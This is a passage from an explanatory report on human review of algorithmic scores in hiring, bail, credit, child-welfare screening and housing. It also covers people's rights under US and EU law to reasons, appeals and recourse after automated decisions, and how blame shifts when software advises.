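Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Staff were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those the software had underrated and about 30 per cent of the others. More than half of the underrated families they investigated later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

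The staff had heard the call, and they could look up the family in the county's records, where the facts were still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the information and the experience helped, but couldn't separate their effects.

The staff may have corrected wrong scores without realising they were wrong, by relying mainly on their own reading of each case. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when the predicted risk of removal was more than 12 points too low, as they would if they had already made up their minds from the call. They didn't ignore the software altogether, since the share of these high-risk cases that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent after it arrived.

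Staff corrected errors unevenly. Except at the very top of the scale, they were not clearly less likely to investigate families whose scores were too high. Scores that are too high are the harmful mistake for families, because they can lead to an investigation for no good reason.

The difference between 57 and 66 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems. Staff overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken labels, but they overrode 34 per cent of all labels. If one label in ten were mistaken (an invented figure), only about four of every 34 overrides would have corrected a faulty score. The other 30 weren't necessarily errors, since the score measures only part of what matters and the county can't investigate everyone. An employer who saw the same pattern among its recruiters shouldn't conclude that their overrides were improving its decisions.

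Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people for each vacancy. Since 2023, software has first recommended 100 candidates, which recruiters can check or skip before doing their own search. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, so that 1 means equal chances. Kaya works for Jobindex.

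| Who chose the candidates | Woman's chance relative to a man's |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

The recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, partly based on how hard the job looked to fill, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from differences between the jobs rather than from how the recruiters worked. A comparison within the same vacancies is more reliable. Where recruiters checked the recommendations, the people they contacted gave a ratio of 0.85, while the software's top candidates would have given 0.71.

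Recruiters achieved only part of this improvement by choosing among the recommended candidates. The ratio was 0.79 for the people they contacted from the software's list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards by searching. A recruiter who receives only a shortlist can't correct it by searching for other candidates.

Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, so they can't easily have balanced the lists on purpose. Perhaps their searches found people whose CVs the model undervalued for other reasons. Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance, not quality, and Jobindex doesn't know which candidates got the jobs. The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, including those with no interest in that line of work.

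### Overrides that made decisions worse

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers also saw CVs and interviewed applicants, and could hire whomever they liked. The researchers measured how long hires stayed, because half left within 99 days and the firms spent weeks training each one.

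The test was useful even as an annotation. People hired after it was introduced stayed just over 25 per cent longer, or about 14 per cent longer counting only jobs that had already ended.

To find out whether managers were right to overrule the test, the researchers counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. She has made three exceptions, because she hired a yellow applicant over three green ones. The most she could have made is eight, by hiring both yellow applicants over all four green ones, so her exception rate is 37.5 per cent. The average rate was about 22 per cent.

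Managers who made more exceptions to the test hired people who stayed for less time, 6 or 7 per cent less for each standard deviation in the exception rate (roughly ten percentage points). People hired by the managers who made exceptions most often stayed about 15 per cent less time than those hired by managers who rarely made them. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made more of them should have hired better people.

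A manager might make many exceptions because her green applicants happen to be weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. Green applicants in this group stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them and about 4 per cent longer than the yellow ones, though the second estimate is imprecise. There was also no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output. At the firms that recorded output per hour, more exceptions did not bring more productive workers.

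The data didn't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The work was also simple and solitary, and an interview may reveal more about someone who has to run a team. It may matter as much that the managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which of their hunches were wrong.

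Bail judges have more at stake, and they see the defendant and hear from the lawyers, while the algorithm has only recorded facts about the person and the case. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city where an algorithm recommends whether to release each defendant before trial. Under the law there, judges should consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, so the researchers could measure the judges' decisions against that aim.

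A lenient judge will see more missed hearings and new arrests because she releases more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. They addressed the selective labels problem by relying on the court's roughly random assignment of cases and looking at similar defendants whom other judges had released.

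Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. The judges made decisions worse even though they knew more than the algorithm, whereas the people who left their prediction sets at the wrong moments in the photograph experiment had no extra information.

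The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm. They were about as experienced as the others and had similar politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't have picked them out by counting overrides.

The two groups differed most in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic characteristics such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing that a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges became more likely to jail other, low-risk defendants. The better judges reacted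 less to such cases. They also more often released people on conditions such as addiction treatment, so they may have prevented some misconduct, not only predicted it. Angelova and colleagues present these differences as suggestive because nobody assigned the judges to think one way or the other.

### Overrides that helped

In an experiment on business credit, giving lenders more discretion led to better decisions, at least for some borrowers. Companies often deliver goods and let the customer pay later, which makes the supplier a lender. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a platform whose AI scores these customers and recommends credit limits. At the end of November 2018, the platform gave about half of 428 lenders a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and told them to use their own expertise and private information. The other lenders saw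 the recommendation as before. Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

The slider mattered partly because moving it changed the platform's report, which removed an obstacle to disagreeing with the AI. Many lenders had to attach that report when they approved credit, and some needed a senior manager's permission to depart from it. Lenders with the slider moved about 18 per cent further from the AI's recommendations than those without it. They didn't lend more overall, but made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, which suggests that they mainly used their discretion to back customers they thought the AI had underrated.

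Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13 per cent more among lenders with the slider. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with social media accounts. The improvement came almost entirely from private companies without such accounts, about which the AI presumably had little information. The lenders' own staff had dealt with these customers through repeat orders and conversations, and some kept notes on what they learned.

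Discretion had the opposite effect where several lenders were competing for the same customer, and those with the slider ended up with worse credit risks. They may have accepted these risks deliberately to win business, since their total orders grew 68 per cent more than other lenders' did, although such a large effect in two months calls for some caution. The AI was designed only to avoid bad debts, while the staff also had to consider sales, so whether their overrides were mistakes depends on which of the two the company cared about.

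Costello and colleagues compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, and even the second group could depart from the AI to some extent. Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams compared people with software more directly, at one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States. Their randomised experiment covered two million applications, and the loans that software approved performed better than those that people approved, according to CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences*. The two results are compatible. *Rise of the Machines*, the researchers' account of the experiment, cites earlier evidence that people can add something when a borrower's credit file is thin, and the slider helped with much the same borrowers.

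College advisers usually have much more contact with the people they make decisions about. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,269 meetings between students at Georgia State University and five specially trained advisers. An algorithm flagged at-risk students, and the advisers chose from 20 kinds of help, such as changing a timetable or sending the student to an instructor. One student had a medical condition that stopped her walking far, so her adviser found her classes in nearby buildings. The algorithm worked from grades and administrative records, which contained nothing about her condition.

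The researchers wanted to know how often advisers used such information well. Suppose two students have identical records and an adviser tells only one of them to see an instructor. If this advice goes with different grades later on, across many such pairs, then the advice changed something, or the adviser was acting on facts the algorithm couldn't see, or both. In symbols, the test looks for cases where

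*A* depends on *Y*, given *X*

where *A* is the adviser's action, *Y* is the student's later result (grades or staying enrolled) and *X* is everything available to the algorithm. Five kinds of help passed the test, and they made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did. The advisers' notes back this up, with frequent mentions of money trouble, family circumstances and career plans.

Passing the test doesn't prove that the advisers chose well. If an adviser sends struggling students to a tutor, her advice will be associated with low grades, even if every student would have done worse without it. Harmful advice could produce the same pattern. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of such records alone can tell these cases apart, and they describe the two-thirds as plausibly expert.

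The advising programme as a whole worked at Georgia State, where the six-year graduation rate was 7 per cent higher, but none of the other ten institutions in the trial saw a significant benefit. Perhaps Georgia State had unusually good advisers, though the study can't show that. Discretion is also less risky in advising than in hiring, because an unnecessary referral takes up only an hour of a student's time, whereas applicants lose the job if they are unjustifiably rejected.

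### Who gets the exceptions

Even overrides that improve decisions on average may help some people far more than others. Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon studied this in rental housing for *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026). They interviewed 88 people who make letting decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California, and asked about applicants who got a home despite a bad record. Landlords have a practical reason to make exceptions, because they earn no rent from a flat while they wait for a perfect tenant.

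Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that landlords mostly made these exceptions for categories of people. After the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, landlords began to overlook foreclosures on applicants' records once the public came to blame predatory lending more than the borrowers. Applicants fared better if their misfortune was one that people had already heard of and forgiven.

Landlords who used fixed rules made exceptions too, and for much the same reasons, but they had to write them into the rules beforehand. For example, a company could tell its software to ignore foreclosures from certain years. Only landlords who judged case by case could respond to something nobody had foreseen. This advantage of human review matters most to people with unusual lives. A review of the study in Jotwell, an online journal where academics recommend each other's work, warns that heavy reliance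 on people's pasts can hold them captive to the worst things they have done.

The bookkeeper would probably depend on this sort of discretion. Recruiters are familiar with gaps spent raising children, and an employer could easily write an exception for them into a rule. Few employers would think to write one for three years of keeping the books on a family farm. A recruiter might make that exception on the spot, or she might make it only for applicants who remind her of herself. The interviews show who receives exceptions but not whether those exceptions were good decisions, because the researchers didn't track whether the tenants paid their rent.

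### When review is likely to help

The table sets the main studies side by side.

| Study | Reviewers | What they had that the model lacked | Outcome | Result of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Online participants | Nothing | Racial balance | Reproduced most of the bias |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline staff | The call and correct records | Investigations, services | Corrected many scores that were too low |
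| Kaya and Bogers | Recruiters | Their own searches | Gender balance | More balanced than software alone |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Hiring managers | Interviews and CVs | Length of stay | Worse with more exceptions |
| Angelova and colleagues | Judges | What they saw and heard in court | Missed hearings, new arrests | Worse for 90% of judges |
| Costello and colleagues | Credit staff | Dealings with the customer | Late payment | Better for little-known firms |
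| Schechtman and colleagues | College advisers | Conversations with students | Grades, staying enrolled | Plausibly better |

Whether reviewers correct the AI's mistakes seems to depend more on the kind of information they have than on how much they have or whether they are professionals. The hotline staff could look up a fact that the software had got wrong, and the credit staff knew how a customer had behaved on earlier orders. Hiring managers and judges are professionals and had plenty of extra information too, but that wasn't enough, perhaps because most of the impressions a reviewer gets from an interview or a court appearance predict very little. The seven studies cover such different jobs that they can only suggest this explanation.

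It is possible to say how good a fact has to be. In the bookkeeping example, 18 of the 140 applicants ranked from 361st to 500th are qualified, so the odds that one of them is qualified are 18 to 122. At the earlier costs of $20 and $90, the employer should interview anyone whose odds are better than 20 to 90. A new fact changes the odds like this:

odds after = odds before × (share of qualified applicants with the fact / share of unqualified applicants with it)

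To justify an interview, the fact has to multiply the odds that the applicant is qualified by about 1.5. Suppose that 6 per cent of qualified applicants in this range have a covering letter describing years of unpaid bookkeeping, and 2 per cent of unqualified ones do. The letter triples the odds to 54 to 122, or about a 31 per cent chance, so the recruiter should offer an interview. Among the last 300 applicants, only eight are qualified, so a fact would have to multiply the odds by about eight. Meehl's broken leg would easily do that, but a confident manner wouldn't change the odds at all if unqualified people have it just as often as qualified ones.

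The formula also shows why reviewers make mistakes even when their facts are true. The gap in the bookkeeper's CV has already lowered her score. If the recruiter sees the gap and marks her down again, the same fact counts twice. The recruiter should count only what the score leaves out, which is hard unless she knows what went into it.

Reviewers also need judgement of their own. The hotline staff had years of practice without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start work after the software arrives will do as well. Training might help replace that experience, for example by having new recruiters assess some applications before they see the score. Encouraging reviewers to disagree may also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, a researcher at Arizona State University, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question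 the AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). But general encouragement to disagree would probably have made most of the bail judges worse, because they already disagreed too much and about the wrong things.

An organisation could instead let only its best reviewers override the software. The bail study suggests that this would work better than one policy for everybody, if the organisation could identify those reviewers. It can't identify them from override rates, so it has to check how their overrides turned out. Because of the selective labels problem, it can do that only for people whom a recruiter interviewed against the software's advice, not for those she rejected against it.

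It also needs a lot of cases. If an override picked at random turned out well half the time, a recruiter with no skill would have about a one in five chance of getting at least 15 out of 25 overrides right. Out of ten such recruiters, two would probably look talented, and the employer would let them overrule the software. A court or a large lender can collect enough decisions to avoid this, but the bookkeeper's employer can't because it has only one vacancy to fill.

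## Whether people can find out and appeal

A bookkeeper whom the employer has wrongly rejected has good reason to point out the mistake. She could explain the gap in her CV, correct a wrong date, or find out what to change before she applies again. This ability to learn of an adverse outcome, contest it, and change what caused it is called recourse.

Defenders of hard gates argue that people can find out about and appeal a refusal more easily than a low rank. A refusal happens to a particular person on a particular day, so lawmakers can require the organisation to tell that person, give reasons and hear an appeal. A low rank provides no clear point at which to apply these duties. If the software rejects the bookkeeper overnight, she knows within hours that her application has been judged. If it ranks her at number 410, she may hear nothing until the employer fills the job weeks later and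 writes to everyone else. The employer will then tell her, truthfully, that another candidate got the job, but not that nobody opened her file.

The argument shows that a refusal could trigger notice, but not that it does. People left off a shortlist are kept waiting, just as they would be under a ranking. American employers generally don't have to give rejected applicants a reason. Whether gates give people better recourse therefore depends on which outcomes create legal duties.

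### Reasons from American lenders

The argument works best in American consumer credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give her the main specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and it can't simply say that her score was too low. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to her score, the name of the agency that supplied the report and a free copy of it. If the notice mentions a missed payment on a card she never owned, she can dispute the entry with the agency, which usually has 30 days to investigate.

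The law requires lenders to tell borrowers less about a worse offer than about a refusal. If a borrower asks for $10,000 and accepts an offer of $5,000, the lender has not taken what the law calls adverse action and doesn't have to give her reasons. A lender that charges her more because of her credit report must normally tell her so, but it can avoid that duty by sending every applicant their credit score with some general information. A borrower who receives that letter doesn't learn that others got a better rate.

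Two job applicants are trying to extend these rights to rankings. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold, whose software scores applicants for employers, arguing that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If the courts agreed, applicants could see their reports and dispute mistakes even when an employer had used the scores only to sort a list.

### Explanations in European law

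In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled on how much an organisation must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her suggested that her credit was good.

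An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed CK a better explanation. The agency gave her nothing more, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK had to go back to court, and the CJEU didn't rule until February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling. Few people would pursue an explanation for that long over a €10 phone contract.

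The judges held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data, so that they can contest the decision. A complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand either. The judges suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For CK, that might mean learning that she would have passed if she had lived at her address a year longer.

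The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. It can no longer withhold information on that ground alone, and must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the agency's interests against the applicant's. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes this as a welcome first step, but points out that consumers still don't get the information directly.

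This right helps less with rankings. It applies only to automated decisions, so it generally doesn't cover a list that a recruiter reads and judges for herself. A rank is also harder to explain without revealing information about other people, because their scores are part of the reason a person ranks where she does. Even in CK's case, which involved a gate, an expert wanted her to see a year's worth of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own. Those scores would help to show whether the agency had applied its rule consistently.

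Regulators have begun to enforce these rules. datenschutz notizen describes a complaint about Unsere Wasserkraft, an Austrian energy supplier that used a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The supplier confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. Austria's data protection authority found that no human had taken part. In September 2025 it barred KSV1870 from scoring that customer for automated decisions without consent. The authority let the supplier keep its automated check, accepting it as necessary for the contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little.

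The same month, Hamburg's regulator fined a financial company €492,000 for giving boilerplate answers to people who asked why its software had refused them a credit card. In both cases, a sudden refusal prompted people to ask questions, but people whose scores have less obvious effects may never ask. The privacy group noyb, which also started the complaint about KSV1870, helped coordinate 2,440 people's requests for their data from another agency, CRIF. The records showed that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores, or roughly 11 per person. According to noyb, people often don't know that companies are using their data this way.

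### A score people can recalculate

SCHUFA wouldn't tell OQ how it had weighted the factors in her score, but it has since published its method. Huertas explains in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the agency replaced about 250 data points with 12 criteria on 17 March 2026. Each criterion earns points, the total runs from 0 to 999, and people can add up their own scores. A free account lets them see their data and challenge mistakes.

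SCHUFA gives someone with no record of payment problems 264 points for that criterion. A person who has just settled an overdue debt gets 100, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA calculates no score while a debt remains unsettled. Several credit enquiries within 28 days now count as one, so people no longer lose points for comparing offers.

A borrower who correctly calculates her new SCHUFA score may still not know why her bank refused her, because the bank may have used an older one. By March 2026, only about a quarter of the companies that had used SCHUFA's older industry scores had switched to the new score, and the old ones will remain available until the end of 2028. She also can't learn the bank's cut-off through the reform, so she can work out that she has 600 points without knowing whether she needs 620 or 700.

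### Changes still under negotiation

Uber drivers have used requests for their personal data to defend their rights at work, as Turki reports. One of the GDPR changes that the European Commission proposed in 2025 would let organisations refuse such requests from people who abuse them for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might try to use this rule to refuse a driver who wants evidence for a lawsuit.

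The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft that national governments discussed in May, would instead require the organisation to show that a request was made with abusive intent. However, its examples of abuse include requests meant to adversely affect a court case, which a company facing a lawsuit might interpret broadly.

National governments have shown little interest in loosening Article 22, and the Parliament seems unlikely to push for it. In June, a joint draft from two of its committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

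The AI Act will do more for people on ranked lists. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk AI system makes or helps make a decision about them. An employer that sorts applications by score would have to say so, even if a recruiter reads every file. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 on fixed start dates for this right, as Digital Policy Alert records, and the rules for employment and credit now start in December 2027. The bookkeeper who came 410th out of 1,000 applicants would then learn that software helped sort them, which would give her a reason to ask about her rank, though the notice itself would not include it.

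### Notice of a demotion

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that demotes a post because it considers it illegal or against its rules must send the author a statement of reasons, just as it must for a removal. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or rule involved, and whether software made the decision. The author has six months to complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't let software alone decide the complaint. The author can also take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. Very small platforms are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules.

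Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, tested these rights against X. In October 2023 he posted about the European Commission's advertising for a proposed law on child abuse images. Other people then told him his account was hard to find in X's search. X eventually explained that its software had wrongly connected his post with child sexual exploitation. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached its contract with him as a paying subscriber and had failed to give him a proper statement of reasons. His compensation was less than two dollars, for the part of his subscription he hadn't been able to use. In a parallel case under the GDPR, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision and ordered X to explain it.

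Mekić won because the law gave him the same right to reasons as someone whose post X had deleted. But he found out about the demotion only because other users noticed it. Demotion is harder to detect than deletion, so a platform that demotes someone without the required notice is much less likely to get caught than one that deletes a post without explanation.

The Act also doesn't require notices for ordinary ranking. A platform must publish the main factors its recommender system uses, but it doesn't have to tell an author that her post reached nobody because the software predicted that people would find it boring. Requiring that would mean sending a notice for nearly every post. Leerssen defines a demotion as an adjustment to a score that predicts engagement, which offers one way to separate the cases that deserve a notice from the rest.

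### How often appeals succeed

According to the European Commission, people have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024. Platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. Far fewer disputes go to independent bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the EU, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed.

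The 30 and 52 per cent figures don't measure how often platforms get decisions wrong, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, and the independent bodies see only the disputes that someone brings to them. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, also finds for the user by default when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content. More than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platforms, but many of those were defaults, made without judging whether the post broke the rules.

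The success rate of appeals can be misleading when few refusals are appealed, as in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers run health plans for Americans on Medicare. The health research organisation KFF reports that these insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million prior authorisation requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded fully or partly. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

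Out of every 1,000 refusals, about 115 were appealed and 93 of those appeals succeeded. Nobody knows how many of the other 885 refusals would have been reversed on appeal, so the share of all refusals that could have been reversed lies between 9 per cent, if none of them would have been, and 98 per cent, if all of them would have been. The next table shows how two invented insurers could report the same success rate.

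| Out of 1,000 refusals | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 600 |
| Wrongly refused patients who appeal | 50 | 50 |
| Rightly refused patients who appeal | 12 | 12 |
| Appeals that succeed | 50 of 62 (81%) | 50 of 62 (81%) |
| Wrong refusals nobody challenges | 50 | 550 |

A random sample avoids this problem. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported on a sample of refusals that Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in 2019. It found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules, far below 81 per cent. The two figures come from different years and measure slightly different things, since a doctor often wins an appeal by sending a document the insurer didn't have. Selection probably still explains most of the difference.

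A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, relies on this kind of figure. The plaintiffs allege that an algorithm that predicts how long patients need care after leaving hospital has a 90 per cent error rate, because more than 90 per cent of appealed refusals are reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Those who appeal are too few and too unusual to establish the error rate for everyone else. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

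About 380,000 appeals succeeded in a year, so many people got care, or more of it, because they received a refusal they could challenge. The low appeal rate weakens the case for gates, since nearly nine in ten refusals went unchallenged even though people had formal notice and a good chance of winning. Nobody can calculate an appeal rate for low rankings, because people ranked low don't know they have anything to appeal.

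Winning an appeal also helps less when places are limited. An insurer can pay for a treatment it wrongly refused, and a platform can restore a post, but an employer that has already filled its only vacancy can do little for the bookkeeper it wrongly rejected.

### The smallest change that would help

Someone who can't overturn a refusal may still be able to pass next time. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu worked out how to find the easiest way for her to do so. Their method covers linear models, which add up points for each fact about a person and compare the total with a cut-off. It solves this problem:

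minimise cost(*a*), subject to score(*x* + *a*) ≥ cut-off

Here *x* is the person's present record and *a* is a change to it. The method allows only changes she could make. She can pay off a credit card or earn a degree, but she can't become younger or lose a degree. The designer also has to decide what makes one change harder than another.

Suppose a borrower who has just settled an overdue debt has a score of 600, and her bank's cut-off is 620. Waiting a year would add 35 points, according to SCHUFA's published scale. The other figures are invented.

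| Change | Points gained | New score | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an unused shop account | 6 | 606 | 1 month |
| Make no credit applications | 15 | 615 | 6 months |
| Do both | 21 | 621 | 6 months |
| Let the settled debt age | 35 | 635 | 12 months |

The applicant can get over the cut-off in six months if she closes the account and stops applying for credit, or in a year if she does nothing. Waiting takes longer but requires less effort. A lender can't tell which she would prefer, so it might be better to give her both options.

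This is much more useful than a standard American notice, which might list too many recent credit enquiries as a reason without giving an acceptable number. It also resembles the explanation the CJEU suggested for CK. A lender or regulator can run the same calculation for everyone the model rejects, to see how hard it is for different groups to pass. Ustun and colleagues did this with credit data and showed that ordinary design choices, such as which facts a model includes, can make recourse harder for some people or remove it.

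A change that raises a borrower's score doesn't necessarily make them more likely to repay. Closing an unused shop account, for example, probably has little effect on repayment. If thousands of borrowers follow advice to close such accounts and default as often as before, the bank will have to raise its cut-off or change the model. Advice is more likely to keep working if following it also reduces the risk of default, as paying off debt does.

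### When only fifty can win

The calculation depends on the cut-off staying where it is. Suppose instead that the borrower is applying for one of 50 business grants, awarded to the highest scorers. Last year the person in 50th place had 620 points and she had 600, so the organiser tells her that 20 more would have matched the lowest-scoring winner. She gains 21 by the next round, but she could still miss out because the cut-off may have risen.

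| Points gained by each rival | Score in 50th place | Her score | With a fixed cut-off of 620 | With 50 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 620 | 621 | Passes | Wins |
| 10 | 630 | 621 | Passes | Loses |
| 21 | 641 | 621 | Passes | Loses |

She now needs 20 points plus however much the bar has risen. The organiser can't know that figure when it advises her, and its advice helps to raise the bar because her rivals receive the same kind of letter. If everyone improves equally, their order is the same after months of effort. Even in the top row, where she wins, she takes the place of the person who came 50th last year, even though that person hasn't become any worse.

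In *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023), João Fonseca and colleagues simulated people who follow such advice while competing for limited places. New applicants kept arriving, and earlier applicants returned with better scores. The advice stayed reliable over time only under a small set of conditions.

An organiser can still explain a past result by truthfully telling someone, "Twenty more points would have matched last year's final winner." This may satisfy her if she wants to know whether the organiser judged her fairly, but the same score may not win next year.

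Some gates also lack a fixed target. If the bookkeeper's employer chooses whatever cut-off gives the recruiter 360 files, applicants are competing for 360 places, and one who improves her score from 62 to 65 may find that the cut-off is now 68. Even if the cut-off were fixed, passing it would guarantee only that the recruiter reads her file, since there is only one job. The advantage of gates is strongest where an organisation can accept everyone who meets its standard, as with many loans, licences and benefits.

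### Refusals that nobody can change

Some models reject a person whatever changes she is able to make. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), by Avni Kothari, Bogdan Kulynych, Tsui-Wei Weng and Berk Ustun, calls such a result a fixed prediction and proposes a way to find it. The method starts with a person's record and works out every other record she could reach through changes open to her. If the model rejects all of them, the prediction is fixed.

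Suppose a lender's model gives up to 200 points for length of credit history and up to 500 for everything else, with a cut-off of 620. A recent immigrant with no local history gets 0 of the 200 points. Even a perfect record on everything else would take her only to 500, so no advice would help her get a loan from this lender now. She could wait, but her credit history won't grow until someone lends to her.

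An accuracy test wouldn't reveal this, because a model can be right about most people while giving some of them no way to pass. A notice might not either. The lender could truthfully write that her credit history was too short, which would meet its duty to give a reason but wouldn't help her get a loan.

A fixed refusal can be just. A lender may have good evidence that some applicants can't repay, and removing every fact that people can't change could make the model less accurate, which would hurt other applicants. But the lender can run the test before using the model. If the lender finds people who could never pass, it could send their applications to an employee who accepts other evidence, such as years of rent payments, or offer them a small first loan to start a credit history.

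## Who is held responsible for the outcome

Suppose a bookkeeper applies for a job, and the employer has set its software to print "do not interview" beside her name. The recruiter rejects her without reading further and may feel that the software made the decision. People who read about the case in a newspaper may blame the recruiter, the employer or the company that sold the model, while a court might hold somebody else liable.

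Responsibility displacement is a shift of blame or legal liability from the party that shaped a decision to another party, or to nobody. Annotations and rankings make this shift easier than automatic rejection does, because they involve a person whom everyone else can blame. The shift matters because people who don't feel responsible may decide less carefully, and a company that can't be sued has less reason to fix its software.

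### Advice as cover

Kentucky's bail reform shows how advice can affect the person who decides. Judges already saw each defendant's risk level when the state added a recommendation against money bail, and Albright used this to test two explanations of what a recommendation does. If it only informs judges about risk, adding it should have changed nothing. If it also reduces the consequences of a mistake for a judge who followed it, judges should have become more lenient.

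She compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk, who got the recommendation, with those just above it, who didn't. Judges saw different risk levels for the two groups even before the reform, so the test is how much the difference between the groups grew after it. The figures in this table are invented.

| Defendants | Lenient decisions before | Lenient decisions after | Change |
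|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the line (recommendation added) | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | +20 |
| Just above the line (no recommendation) | 40 of 100 | 42 of 100 | +2 |

Here the recommendation would account for 18 extra lenient decisions, a rise of 36 per cent on the original 50.

Albright's own estimate by this method was around 40 per cent. But the reform also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had been ignoring, so part of the rise could have come from the prediction. To find out how much, she looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation doesn't. Decisions on either side of that line suggested that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the rest, she concluded that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases.

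Judges also became about 15 percentage points more lenient towards people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors. The label "low risk" can't have added much to what the judges already knew about these defendants.

Albright thinks judges expected to share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. Her results fit that explanation but don't prove it, because she observed only what judges did. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the legislature wanted.

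Even wrong advice can influence decisions. Albright cites a study of sentencing guidelines in which calculation mistakes made some recommendations too harsh or too lenient, and these errors affected the sentences.

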